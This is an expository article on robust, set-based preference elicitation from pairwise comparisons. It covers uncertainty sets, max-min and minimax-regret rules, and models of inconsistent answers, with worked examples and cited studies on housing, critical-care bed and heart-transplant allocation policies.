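# Online preference elicitation from inconsistent pairwise answers

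## How can an adviser recommend an option when it only partly knows what the agent wants?

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to find out what they want, so that an adviser, often a computer program, can recommend something suitable. The adviser can rarely ask enough questions to learn the person's preferences in full, and people sometimes give answers that contradict their own preferences. One approach, called set-based or robust, handles the remaining uncertainty without probabilities. The adviser keeps a set of all the preferences the person might have, removes those that conflict with the answers, and recommends the option with the best worst case across the preferences that remain.

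Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) motivate *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* with a case from Los Angeles. More than 66,000 people there were homeless on any given night, and only 22,769 housing units had become available over the past year. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority needed a policy for allocating the units. An efficient policy would keep returns to homelessness as low as possible. An equitable one might favour those in greatest need, or try to close a racial gap, since Black people were returning to homelessness at almost twice the rate of White people. A policy that does well on one aim may do badly on another, so someone has to decide how much of each to give up.

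An official in that position can look at two policies and say which she prefers, but stating a full set of priorities is much harder. One reason is that the weight on an attribute should depend on how much the options differ in it. If the candidate policies differ by only two percentage points in the share of people still housed after a year, that share should count for little in the choice, however much the official cares about it in general. If they differ by forty points, it should count for a great deal. People tend to miss this when they state weights. In the two experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), the importance weights that participants stated directly did not respond to the range of outcomes. Two less direct methods, based on trade-offs and on the swing from an attribute's worst level to its best, gave weights that did respond,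 though by less than theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports a similar shortfall for both methods tested there.

In a comparison, by contrast, the official sees the actual levels side by side and needs no scale of importance. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) describe the common view that people struggle to express the size of their utility but can reliably rank things, inconsistencies aside.

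Questions that are easier to answer can still produce biased answers. In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) gave people a known set of values to apply, so that any distortion had to come from how they expressed those values. In the first of the two studies, 80 business students judged ski trips on behalf of an imaginary company. Participants found choosing among three trips the most realistic task and felt most confident about it, yet their choices gave the most excess weight to bad attribute levels. Filling in a value to make two trips equally good took them longest and felt hardest, and they gave far too much weight to the attribute they were filling in. These choices were among three options rather than two, but an adviser should probably still expect people to be comfortable making comparisons and to get them somewhat wrong.

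### Options, weights and questions

The adviser describes each option by a list of numerical attributes, x = (x₁, …, x_J). In the Los Angeles case study, Vayanos and colleagues generated 25 candidate policies and scored them on 17 attributes. One was effectiveness, the expected share of people still housed after a year. Two measured how easy a policy is to interpret, and the other 14 concerned fairness across race, age and gender.

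The person whose preferences matter is the agent, here the official. The model gives her a utility vector u, a list of weights with one entry per attribute, and an option is worth the weighted sum

u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u_Jx_J.

The assumption is only that her preferences behave as if she had these weights. She doesn't have to be able to write them down, and if she knew them, she could just give them to the adviser.

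In a pairwise question, the adviser shows the agent two options, and she says which one she prefers or that she prefers neither. The adviser could also ask how strong her preference is, but Vayanos and colleagues note that plain choices tend to produce fewer errors. They also note that surveys usually stop at around ten questions to avoid tiring the respondent. Ten questions can cover only a small share of the possible pairs, since 25 policies form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 of them. In offline elicitation, the adviser fixes all its questions before seeing any answer. In online elicitation, it asks them one at a time, and each may depend on the earlier answers.

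The options the adviser can ask about form the question set, and those it can recommend form the recommendation set, R. The two sets are often the same, but they don't have to be. For example, a shopkeeper can learn from a customer's opinion of a laptop that is out of stock. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) separate the two sets completely. They ask people to compare hypothetical results of a system for allocating donor hearts, whether or not any existing policy achieves them, and then search for a policy that does well according to the weights learned from the answers.

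A small example with two attributes, efficiency and fairness, shows how the method works. Option A scores 1 on efficiency and 0 on fairness, and option B scores 0 on efficiency and 1 on fairness. The agent puts weight w on efficiency and 1−w on fairness, where w is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the adviser. Option A is therefore worth w to her, and option B is worth 1−w.

### The uncertainty set and two rules for recommending

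Before the first answer the adviser must say which utility vectors it considers possible. These make up the uncertainty set, U. Vayanos and colleagues take it to be a bounded polyhedron, a region with flat sides, which one can write as

U = {u : Bu ≥ b}.

Each row of the matrix B, together with the matching entry of b, is one linear inequality on the weights. The example needs four: u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0, u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1 and −u₁ − u₂ ≥ −1. The last two force the weights to sum to 1. An adviser with prior knowledge adds rows. If it knew that the agent cares about efficiency at least as much as fairness, it would add u₁ − u₂ ≥ 0.

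The adviser now needs a rule for choosing an option while u could be anywhere in U. One possibility is to look at each option's guaranteed utility, the lowest value that it can have over the set, and to recommend the option for which this is highest. This is the max-min rule:

max over x in R of [ min over u in U of u·x ].

One can picture an adversary who sees the recommendation and then picks the agent's weights from U. Before any question, the weights need only be non-negative and sum to 1, so the adversary does the most harm by putting all the weight on the option's lowest-scoring attribute. The option's guaranteed utility is therefore its lowest score. A and B both have a guaranteed utility of 0, because w could be 0 or 1.

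The other rule looks at what the agent could lose. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, build it up in steps. Fix an option x and a rival x′. The most that the agent could lose by getting x when she could have had x′ is the maximum of u·x′ − u·x over all u in U. The worst-case regret of x is the largest such loss against any rival in the recommendation set, and the adviser recommends the option with the smallest worst-case regret:

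min over x in R of [ max over u in U, x′ in R of (u·x′ − u·x) ].

Both options in the example have a regret of 1. If w is 0, an agent who receives A gets nothing and misses an option worth 1, and the same is true of B if w is 1.

So far the two rules agree that A and B are equally bad. They disagree if the adviser can recommend only A or a new option C, which scores 0.1 on both attributes and is therefore worth 0.1 whatever w is. The max-min rule recommends C, which guarantees 0.1, while A guarantees 0. The regret rule recommends A, because the agent can lose at most 0.1 by taking A but might lose 0.9 by taking C. Max-min protects her against ending up with very little, while the regret rule protects her against ending up far below what she could have had. She may care about that even when the odds are small. Boutilier and colleagues mention procurement clients who wanted a firm limit on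 how much money they might be giving up.

Adding an option can also make the adviser switch between two others. If B is available again, the regret of A rises to 1, because w might be 0 and B would then be worth 1. The regret of C is still 0.9, so the adviser switches from A to C. Boutilier and colleagues concede that this violates what decision theorists call the principle of irrelevant alternatives. They also report the broader complaint that minimax regret is too cautious, and that an adviser might as well form its own probabilities.

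Their answer is mostly practical. Sensible probabilities over many different users' utility functions are hard to obtain, while bounds are easier to obtain and compute with, and in their experiments a fairly small number of questions reduced regret to very low levels. This is a good defence when the adviser can ask questions, but a weak one when it cannot. Max-min is no better in that case, since it is usually considered the more conservative of the two rules.

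Both rules treat utility as a quantity because the adviser will not have the agent's complete ranking of the options, which would be enough to identify the best one. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, an adviser that knows only that the agent might prefer something else can't tell how much worse off she could be, or whether another question is worth her time.

### What an error-free answer does

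Suppose the agent compares options x and y, prefers x, and makes no mistake. Then u·x ≥ u·y, or equivalently

u·(x − y) ≥ 0.

The vectors u that satisfy this inequality fill a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary that passes through the origin at right angles to x − y. The adviser keeps the part of U that lies in this half-space and discards the rest. In practice it adds one more row to B, with a 0 in b, so the set is still a polyhedron after any number of answers. If the agent says that she is indifferent, the inequality becomes an equation and only the slice of U on the boundary is left. (A strict preference strictly calls for ">" and not "≥". Vayanos and colleagues show that the looser version changes neither the best questions nor their worst-case value.)

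In the example, "A over B" means w ≥ 1 − w, so w is at least 1/2. Half the interval is gone.

| Option | Guaranteed utility before | Regret before | Guaranteed utility after "A over B" | Regret after "A over B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The adviser should now recommend A under either rule. A's regret is 0, so if A and B are the only options, A is certainly a best choice, even though w could still be anything from 1/2 to 1. The adviser typically needs to know the weights only as far as the recommendation depends on them. More questions could rule out lower values of w and so raise A's guaranteed utility above 1/2, but the agent would still end up with A.

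The adviser learns less from some questions. Had it asked about A and C and heard "A over C", it would have learned only that w is at least 0.1, leaving nine-tenths of the interval. If the weights are non-negative, it learns nothing from asking about two options when one scores at least as high as the other on every attribute, because the agent can only confirm that this option is at least as good.

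If the agent's answers contain no errors, her true utility vector survives every cut, so a guarantee computed over the remaining set holds for her. New methods still rely on this. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) assumes that a unique true utility function exists and that neither the response nor the modeler's record of it contains an error. A single mistaken answer would invalidate the guarantee, because the cut would discard the half of the set that contains her true vector. An adviser that allows for mistakes moves the boundary back a little, so that it also keeps vectors that narrowly disagree with an answer.

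### Setting a scale for utility

After "A over B", option A guarantees 1/2, but that number has no natural unit. If the weights (0.6, 0.4) account for all of an agent's preferences, then so do (6, 4) and (0.06, 0.04), because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the answer to any pairwise question.

The adviser has to bound the set of weights it considers. Suppose it allowed any non-negative weights, and the agent had said "A over B". The weights might all be 0, so A would guarantee 0, the same as B, and the answer would give the max-min rule no reason to prefer A. The weights might also be arbitrarily large, so the regret of recommending B would have no upper limit. Vayanos and colleagues list three ways to bound the set, which differ more than they appear to.

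The first is to let every weight lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so that U is a box. This requires the least knowledge, since the adviser need not even know whether the agent likes or dislikes an attribute. However, the box limits the scale of the weights without fixing it. It contains both (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2), as well as the vector of zeros, which would belong to an agent who cares about none of the attributes. This is a serious problem for the max-min rule. In the two-option example, with the box in place of the weights (w, 1−w), A and B each guarantee −1 at the start. The answer "A over B" leaves (−1, −1) in the set, so each still guarantees −1 afterwards, whereas the regret for A falls from 2 to 0.

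Another way is to require non-negative weights that sum to 1, as in the worked example. Johnston and colleagues used this scale when they asked people to compare policies for giving scarce critical-care beds to Covid-19 patients. It assumes that the adviser knows the direction of every attribute and has reversed the sign where less is better, so that more is never worse. For example, one interpretability attribute in the Los Angeles study is the number of branching points in the decision tree that defines a policy, and a higher number makes the policy harder to follow. The attributes also need comparable units, because an option's worst case before any question is its lowest score, and an attribute recorded in thousands will never be the lowest.

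The third choice measures options against a benchmark option x̄, such as the policy now in force. The weights stay between −1 and 1 and must also satisfy u·x̄ = 1. A guaranteed utility of 1.2 then means at least 20 per cent better than the benchmark, which is easier to explain to an official than a bare number. The adviser has to assume that the agent places a positive value on the benchmark, and must choose the benchmark carefully. If x̄ scores 1 on both efficiency and fairness, the two conditions give exactly the weights (w, 1−w) of the example. But if x̄ is option A, they force the weight on efficiency to equal 1, while the weight on fairness can be at most 1. B can then never be worth more than A, so the adviser has decided in favour of A before asking any questions.

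The last two choices contain an equation, so the resulting set is flat. With two attributes, it is a line segment and has no area. Vayanos and colleagues prove their results for sets that are not flat, but they note that the results extend to flat sets with more complicated proofs.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

In a weighted sum, attributes trade against each other at a constant rate. An official who would give up one point of effectiveness for two points of equity must accept the same exchange whether the policy is already very equitable or barely equitable. Real preferences may well be different, since the importance of one attribute can depend on the level of another. Boutilier and colleagues use a more general form, a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of attributes, for example f₁(efficiency, fairness) + f₂(fairness, simplicity). The weighted sum is the special case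 with one attribute per group. Large enough groups can represent any utility function, but the number of unknown values grows quickly with group size, and the adviser can ask only ten or so questions.

The adviser can fix some of this by choosing better attributes. The sum has to be linear in the attributes, but the attributes can be any function of the underlying results. Vayanos and colleagues include the average outcome of the worst-off racial group as an attribute, and do the same for age and gender. An official who cares especially about whichever group is doing worst can then express this through an ordinary weight. This approach only works for interactions that the adviser thought of beforehand.

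There is also a reason to accept the restriction to linear utility. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utilities can take any form in which more is never worse, finding the best option for two people can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. In their heart-transplant study, they also compared the linear model with predictions by large language models, which used participants' answers and any explanations they gave in their own words. None of these predictors was more accurate than the learned linear weights. This is encouraging for linear utility, at least for outcomes of that kind, although a model with a few explicit interaction terms would have been a more direct test.

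Attributes that nobody listed are a more awkward problem, because no question can reveal them. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study, where a policy for allocating beds may affect fairness in ways that its recorded features don't capture. The guarantee covers only the weights in U, which apply only to listed attributes. An adviser could therefore recommend an option with a calculated regret of 0 that the official would immediately reject. Johnston and colleagues suggest first asking stakeholders which features the description should include.

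A weighted sum also ignores attitudes to risk. A policy's attributes are often estimates, and an official might prefer a policy that will certainly keep 50 per cent of people housed to one with equal chances of keeping 30 or 70 per cent housed. A weighted sum rates the two as equal because they have the same average. Vayanos and colleagues say that they study trade-offs between attributes, not attitudes to risk.

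To learn about those, the adviser needs a different sort of question. In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025), the agent compares a sure outcome r₂ with a lottery that pays r₃ with probability p and r₁ otherwise. If she prefers the sure outcome, her utility function must satisfy (1−p)·u(r₁) + p·u(r₃) ≤ u(r₂). Her answer again rules out some possible utility functions, but the unknown is now the shape of a curve rather than a list of weights. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) applies the idea to S-shaped curves, which bend one way for gains and the other way for losses. Its carefully chosen questions narrowed the range of possible curves much better than a randomized scheme did. These curves describe a single quantity, such as money, whereas the officials in Los Angeles had to weigh seventeen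 attributes.

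## How do inconsistent answers narrow the set of possible utilities?

### Wrong answers and contradictions

Suppose the official's true weight on efficiency is 0.25, so option A is worth 0.25 to her and option B is worth 0.75. She misreads the table and answers "A over B". An adviser that takes this as certain keeps only the weights from 0.5 to 1, recommends A, and calculates a regret of 0, but her actual regret is 0.5. Her answer was inconsistent because it disagreed with her utility vector. The adviser can't detect this, because half of the weights it started with fit the answer.

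The adviser then asks her to compare A with a new option D, which scores 0.3 on both attributes and is worth 0.3 whatever w is. She reads the table correctly this time and picks D, which implies that w is at most 0.3. No weight is both at least 0.5 and at most 0.3, so the uncertainty set is empty and the adviser has no worst case to calculate. The adviser can detect the inconsistency but has no basis for deciding which answer is wrong.

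If a weighted sum describes her preferences, any answers that contradict each other must include a wrong one, but many wrong answers never produce a contradiction. An adviser that accepted "A over B" would conclude that A was worth at least 0.5 and would have no reason to compare it with D. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) finds this weakness in an earlier method, which picks its questions so that the set of possible utilities never becomes empty. After one wrong answer, later truthful ones can only move the estimate towards the boundary it should have crossed, here w = 0.5. The method is most sensitive to errors in the early answers. It was more accurate than several non-adaptive designs when respondents made few errors, but not when they made many.

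Errors are probably common enough to make trusting every answer risky. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people who face the same risky choice again choose the same way about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely on every answer, this implies an error rate of roughly 8 to 15 per cent, and only about a 20 to 43 per cent chance that ten answers are all correct. On these figures, an adviser that trusts all ten answers will discard the true vector more often than not, though choices between policies may be more or less reliable than choices between gambles.

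Contradictions can also come from honest, careful answers. An official who likes balance might prefer an option scoring 0.4 on both attributes to A and also to B. The first preference implies that w is at most 0.4, and the second that it is at least 0.6. She has made no mistake, but no weighted sum can represent her preferences. Chen and Liu also mention that a person's utility may change with circumstances, in which case there is no single vector to find. All these cases look the same to the adviser, who sees only a list of inconsistent answers.

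### A budget for the total error

To explain why people answer wrongly, Vayanos and colleagues assume that the official responds to an option's true value u·x plus an idiosyncratic shock unrelated to her weights. A small shock can reverse her choice if A is worth 0.48 and B is worth 0.52, but it takes a large one if the values are 0.25 and 0.75.

The adviser therefore gives each answer some slack. Let question k show option xᵏ first and option yᵏ second, and let εₖ ≥ 0 be the amount of utility by which answer k may depart from the agent's utility vector. The answer then requires one of the following:

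- "first": u·(xᵏ − yᵏ) ≥ −εₖ
- "indifferent": −εₖ ≤ u·(xᵏ − yᵏ) ≤ εₖ
- "second": u·(xᵏ − yᵏ) ≤ εₖ

The inconsistency budget Γ limits the total slack over all K answers. The updated uncertainty set is

The set U_Γ contains every utility u in U for which some ε₁, …, ε_K ≥ 0 with ε₁ + … + ε_K ≤ Γ meet the condition for every answer.

One can also test a vector u without slacks. For each answer, the shortfall is how much less the chosen option is worth than the rejected one under u, or 0 if it is worth at least as much. For an "indifferent" answer, the shortfall is the absolute difference between the two options' values. The vector stays in the set if the shortfalls add up to no more than Γ.

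In the two-option example, the answer "A over B" now requires w − (1 − w) ≥ −Γ, or w ≥ (1 − Γ)/2. With Γ = 0.2, w is at least 0.4. Option A is therefore worth at least 0.4, and its maximum regret is 0.2, because option B would be worth 0.6 at w = 0.4.

| Budget Γ | Weights left after "A over B" | Guaranteed utility of A | Regret of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
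| 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

At Γ = 1 the answer has no effect. Choosing Γ is a separate problem, but the table gives an idea of how much less an answer narrows the set of possible utilities when the allowance is generous.

All the answers draw on the same budget. If the official says "A over B" twice, the disagreement of any weight below 0.5 counts twice against the budget, and Γ = 0.2 leaves the weights from 0.45 upwards. If she says "A over B" and later "B over A", the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 remain, as if she had said she was indifferent. The budget model thus treats a reversal as evidence that the two options are close in value. This is sensible if she was wavering, but not if she misread the table one of the two times.

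The set is still a polyhedron. With 17 attributes and ten answers, the adviser has 27 unknowns (17 weights and ten slacks), and every condition on them is linear. Finding an option's guaranteed utility is therefore a linear program, a standard problem that solvers handle very quickly even at much larger sizes. Finding its regret takes one linear program for each rival. Without the slacks, the adviser would have to write a separate inequality for every group of answers whose combined error might exceed Γ, which makes 1,023 inequalities for ten answers.

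Linearity also helps the adviser choose questions. Every linear minimisation has a dual, a linear maximisation with the same value. The adviser can therefore replace the adversary's search for the worst weights with extra variables in its own maximisation. Vayanos and colleagues use this to combine the choice of questions, the recommendations and the worst case in a single program.

Γ is an amount of utility, so its meaning depends on the scale of the weights, which the box of weights between −1 and 1 does not fix. Suppose the agent says "A over B" and Γ is 0.2. The vector (0, 1) has a shortfall of 1 and is removed, but (0, 0.2), which expresses the same preferences, has a shortfall of 0.2 and stays. In the box, every pattern of preferences remains possible after every answer if the weights are small enough. The vector of zeros always stays because its shortfall is always 0, so the set can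 never become empty, however badly the answers conflict. The set can become empty if the weights must sum to 1.

*Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) uses a similar budget and separates errors in judging what an outcome is worth from errors in perceiving the outcome. A person who misperceives sees X + δ when the true outcome is X, and the adviser puts bounds on δ. A shared budget suits misperception less well. Suppose the official may misread any score by up to 0.05. If her weights are non-negative and sum to 1, each option's value can be off by 0.05 and each comparison by 0.1. To cover ten comparisons, the adviser would need Γ = 1, which is so large that "A over B" would no longer rule out any value of w. Allowing each answer its own slack of 0.1 would work better, because it keeps w at 0.45 or more.

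### A limit on the number of wrong answers

Bertsimas and O'Hair, in *Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion* (2013), count the wrong answers and ignore how wrong they are. Each answer gets a binary variable φₖ, which is 1 if the adviser treats the answer as reversed and 0 otherwise. When the agent picks the first option, the conditions are

u·(xᵏ − yᵏ) + Mφₖ ≥ 0 and u·(xᵏ − yᵏ) ≤ M(1 − φₖ),

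where M is a constant larger than any possible difference in utility. If φₖ is 0, the left-hand condition is the ordinary error-free inequality and the other has no effect. If φₖ is 1, the left-hand condition has no effect and the other turns the answer round. A final constraint, φ₁ + … + φ_K ≤ γK, limits the reversals to a fraction γ of the answers. The device is still in use: *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* assumes error-free answers in its main analysis but shows in an appendix how to add these variables when utility is a curve.

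Under this model, a vector remains in the set of possible utilities if it disagrees with at most γK answers. The set is the same whether the adviser reverses the suspect answers or drops them, because γK is a maximum in either case.

When reversals are allowed, the set of possible weights is usually not a single polyhedron. Take the official who said "A over B" and "D over A", and allow one of the two answers to be reversed. If "A over B" is wrong, w is at most 0.3. If "D over A" is wrong, w is at least 0.5. The set is therefore two separate pieces, 0 to 0.3 and 0.5 to 1, and her true weight of 0.25 is in the lower one. Under a budget, the smallest Γ that any weight can satisfy is 0.2, and only w = 0.5 satisfies it. With Γ = 0.3, the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 remain. The budget model treats both answers as near misses and puts w in the middle. The reversal model treats one answer as plainly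 false and excludes the weights between 0.3 and 0.5, which contradict both answers. The midpoint of the reversal model's set is a risky estimate for an adviser to use because it can fall in a gap.

The number of pieces grows as the limit on reversed answers rises. With ten answers, there are 11 ways to reverse at most one, 56 ways to reverse at most two, and 176 ways to reverse at most three. The adviser can solve a linear program for each pattern or search the patterns with a mixed-integer solver, which handles the binary variables directly. Either method is manageable for ten answers and one recommendation. It is harder to choose questions by comparing the worst cases that might follow from each, because a problem with binary variables has no simple dual to include in the larger program.

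The number of errors the limit allows also rises in whole steps. Ten per cent of nine answers is 0.9, so an adviser with a 10 per cent limit allows no errors until the tenth answer. If it asks questions one at a time, it treats every answer as certain for nearly the whole interview.

A reversal can account for an error of any size, including a complete misreading. The model works badly when a respondent faces many close calls. If she is almost indifferent between the options in most of her ten questions, she might get three or four wrong by tiny amounts, and a limit of one reversal would then exclude her true utility vector.

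### A probability that each answer is right

Toubia and colleagues keep every vector and change how likely each one is. They assume that the respondent picks the better option with a fixed probability p and that all vectors in U are initially equally likely. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability density by p for the vectors that agree with it and by 1 − p for the rest. If p is 0.8, the answer "A over B" raises the probability that w is at least 0.5 from 50 to 80 per cent.

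Another way to describe this update leads to the mixture of polyhedra that the method uses. An answer that is right 80 per cent of the time behaves as if it were reliable with probability 0.6 and a coin toss with probability 0.4, since the coin is right half the time and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. In general the reliable share is a = 2p − 1. The adviser doesn't know which answers were reliable, so it considers every possible group of them. Each group defines a polyhedron, the vectors that fit all the answers in the group, and a group of n answers out of K receives the weight

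aⁿ(1 − a)ᴷ⁻ⁿ.

If no vector fits a group, the group's weight becomes 0 and the other weights are scaled up to sum to 1. The result is a weighted mixture of uniform distributions, one for each polyhedron.

These weights are exact only if each question splits each polyhedron into equal parts, and the method is designed to choose questions that do so. For "A over B" followed by "D over A", they assign 45 per cent probability to utility weights below 0.3, 5 per cent to those between 0.3 and 0.5, and 50 per cent to those above 0.5. Bayes' rule applied directly gives about 35, 6 and 59 per cent. The approximation correctly assigns little probability to the middle range, but it assigns too much to the lower range because the comparison with D did not produce an even split.

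Ten answers produce 1,024 groups and sixteen produce 65,536. To keep respondents from waiting, Toubia and colleagues reuse earlier calculations. When there are many questions, they also work through the groups in order of weight and stop after one second.

In a sense the mixture can accommodate any number of errors of any size, because contradictory answers only spread the probability more widely. But it never rules out a vector as long as p is less than 1, which is a drawback for a cautious adviser. After any number of answers, w = 0 remains possible, so the guaranteed utility of A stays at 0. Toubia and colleagues avoid this problem by using the mixture for a best estimate, a weighted average of the polyhedra's centres. An adviser that wanted a guarantee would first have to discard the least likely vectors, which again means deciding how much error to allow.

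A single p for all questions is also unrealistic, since people make more mistakes when two options are close. Toubia and colleagues acknowledge this and test how much it matters by simulating respondents who make more errors on close calls. They combined four kinds of population with six ways of choosing eight questions. In all 24 combinations, estimates that allowed for errors were closer to the true weights than estimates that assumed none. Accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of p, and got worse only when p came close to describing random or perfect answers. This is good evidence for allowing some error, even with a crude model of it, but it concerns the accuracy of an estimate rather than the quality of a worst-case guarantee.

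### What a cycle of answers means

Consider three options, X, Y and Z, each scoring 1 on its own attribute and 0 on the other two. Their utilities are the three weights u₁, u₂ and u₃, which are non-negative and sum to 1. The agent says "X over Y", "Y over Z" and "Z over X". No weight vector makes all three true as strict preferences.

With a zero budget and the looser "≥" inequalities, the answers require u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ u₃ ≥ u₁. This is only possible if all three weights equal 1/3, so each option has a guaranteed utility of 1/3 and a regret of 0. This is strange because the agent's answers are as contradictory as three answers can be, yet the adviser concludes that it knows her weights exactly. A coherent ranking of X over Y over Z would have left a region of possible weights, and X's guaranteed utility would still have been 1/3.

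A positive budget gives a more reasonable result, in which a contradictory agent gets a weaker guarantee than a coherent one. The shortfalls around the cycle always add up to the difference between the largest and smallest weights. With Γ = 0.2, the set therefore contains every vector whose weights lie within 0.2 of each other, which forms a hexagon around the point of equal weights. Each option guarantees 0.2 and has a regret of 0.2. If the agent had given three coherent answers (X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z), X would have guaranteed about 0.27 with the same budget.

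A 10 per cent reversal limit allows no reversals among three answers, so no weight vector fits the strict preferences. The adviser could raise the limit to one reversal in three. Reversing any one answer breaks the cycle and leaves one of three rankings, X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X or Z–X–Y. Each ranking corresponds to a triangular region of weights, and the three regions meet only where all the weights are equal. Every option comes last in one of these rankings, where its weight could be 0 while another option's is 1. Each option therefore still has a guaranteed utility of 0 and a maximum regret of 1, as it did before the first question.

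The probabilistic model with p = 0.8 ends up closer to the reversal model. It gives those three rankings a combined probability of 80 per cent and shares the other 20 per cent among the three opposite ones. It doesn't treat the cycle as a sign that the weights are close together.

Whether the adviser has learned anything from the cycle depends on what it believes caused it. If the agent was torn between three similar options, the hexagon is the right set of utilities, and she loses little whichever one is chosen. If she clicked the wrong button once, one of the three rankings is right, and the adviser needs another answer to find out which.

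### Is the budget model less conservative?

Vayanos and colleagues argue that their budget is less conservative than the reversal limit because it permits an inconsistent answer only when the agent "marginally" prefers one option to the other. The budget excludes large errors, which they consider unlikely.

In some cases the choice of model makes a big difference. Suppose only two of ten answers put a lower limit on w. "A over B" requires w to be at least 0.5, and "A over C" requires it to be at least 0.1. A 10 per cent limit lets the adversary reverse any one answer, and it will reverse "A over B". Option A then guarantees only 0.1, and its regret against B is 0.8. With Γ = 0.2, the adversary can push w no lower than 0.4, so A guarantees 0.4 with a regret of 0.2. Under the reversal model, the recommendation depends on the information left after the adversary reverses the most useful answer,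 which can be very little when the adviser has asked only a few well-chosen questions.

Still, neither set always contains the other, so the claim can't hold in general. After "A over B" alone, the 10 per cent limit allows no reversal and A guarantees 0.5, compared with 0.4 under the budget. The budget can also be more permissive after ten answers. A vector that disagrees with all ten by 0.01 each has a total shortfall of only 0.1, which is well within the budget, but it reverses ten answers when the limit allows one. Which model is more cautious depends on Γ and γ and on how many of the questions were close.

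A smaller set helps only if it still contains the true vector. The official at the start of this section preferred B by 0.5 but answered "A over B" because she misread the table. With Γ = 0.2, the adviser would guarantee her a value of at least 0.4 from option A and a loss of at most 0.2, when A is worth 0.25 to her and the loss is 0.5. A budget of 0.5 would cover the mistake, but the adversary can apply that amount to any answer, so the adviser would also have to weaken what it learned from all her careful answers.

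The likelihood of such a mistake depends on what causes errors. Suppose each option's shock follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent who prefers one option by 0.1 will then choose the other about 24 per cent of the time, but one who prefers it by 0.5 will do so only about twice in 10,000 choices. Under those assumptions, Vayanos and colleagues are right to rule out large errors. Errors from limited attention or misperception, two of the causes Chen and Liu list, need not follow this pattern. For example, someone who has stopped reading the table is about as likely to get an easy question wrong as a hard one.

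Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, test both kinds of limit on the same problem. A simulated public health official divides a fund among eight projects that benefit children's services and cancer services, and the adviser knows the official's utility function only through comparisons. In one version, the total error may not exceed Γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the utility that the best allocation guarantees falls as Γ rises. In the other, up to 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the answers may be wrong. This turns the search for the worst utility function into a mixed-integer program, while the total-error version stays linear. Wu and colleagues report that their method copes very well with a limit on total error. They did not match the two limits to the same underlying mistakes, so the results are weak evidence about which limit protects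 the official better. They also used up to 98 comparisons, on a ten-by-ten grid, and losing one answer matters much less among 98 than among ten.

To allow for both wavering and carelessness, an adviser could combine the two limits, dropping at most one answer and applying a small budget to the rest. With ten answers, finding each option's guaranteed utility would mean solving eleven linear programs, which still takes little computation. The bigger drawback is that the adviser would need more questions, because no conclusion could depend on a single answer, and it can ask only about ten.

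## How large an allowance for inconsistency is right?

An adviser that allows for errors in the official's answers has to choose the size of the allowance, Γ. If Γ is too small, her true utility vector may fall outside the uncertainty set, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply to her. If Γ is too large, her answers rule out almost no utility vectors.

The housing data give some idea of how much a larger allowance for inconsistency slows the reduction of regret. Vayanos and colleagues measure worst-case regret on a scale from 1, the regret before any questions, to 0, the regret when the utility vector is known. After ten questions asked one at a time, an adviser that allowed for no errors, and encountered none, had reduced regret to 0.23. An adviser that allowed for errors with a standard deviation of 0.025 reduced it only to 0.49, and one that allowed for 0.05 only to 0.57. Even the smaller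 allowance made the reduction about a third smaller.

### A rule based on random shocks

To set Γ, Vayanos and colleagues assume that the random shock to each option's value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. When she compares two options, only the difference between their shocks matters, and that difference has variance 2σ². If the shocks are independent, the differences over K questions add up to a total with variance 2Kσ², or a standard deviation of σ√(2K). With probability p, a normal variable with mean 0 stays below √2·erf⁻¹(2p − 1) standard deviations, where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics software. Multiplying the two gives the rule:

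Γ = 2σ√K · erf⁻¹(2p − 1).

For p = 90 per cent, erf⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.906, so ten questions need a budget of about 5.7σ.

| σ | Γ for ten questions | Guaranteed utility of A after "A over B" | Regret of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

(The paper gives the standard deviation of the total as 2σ√K, which doesn't fit its own formula. If that figure were right, Γ would have to be about 1.4 times as large.)

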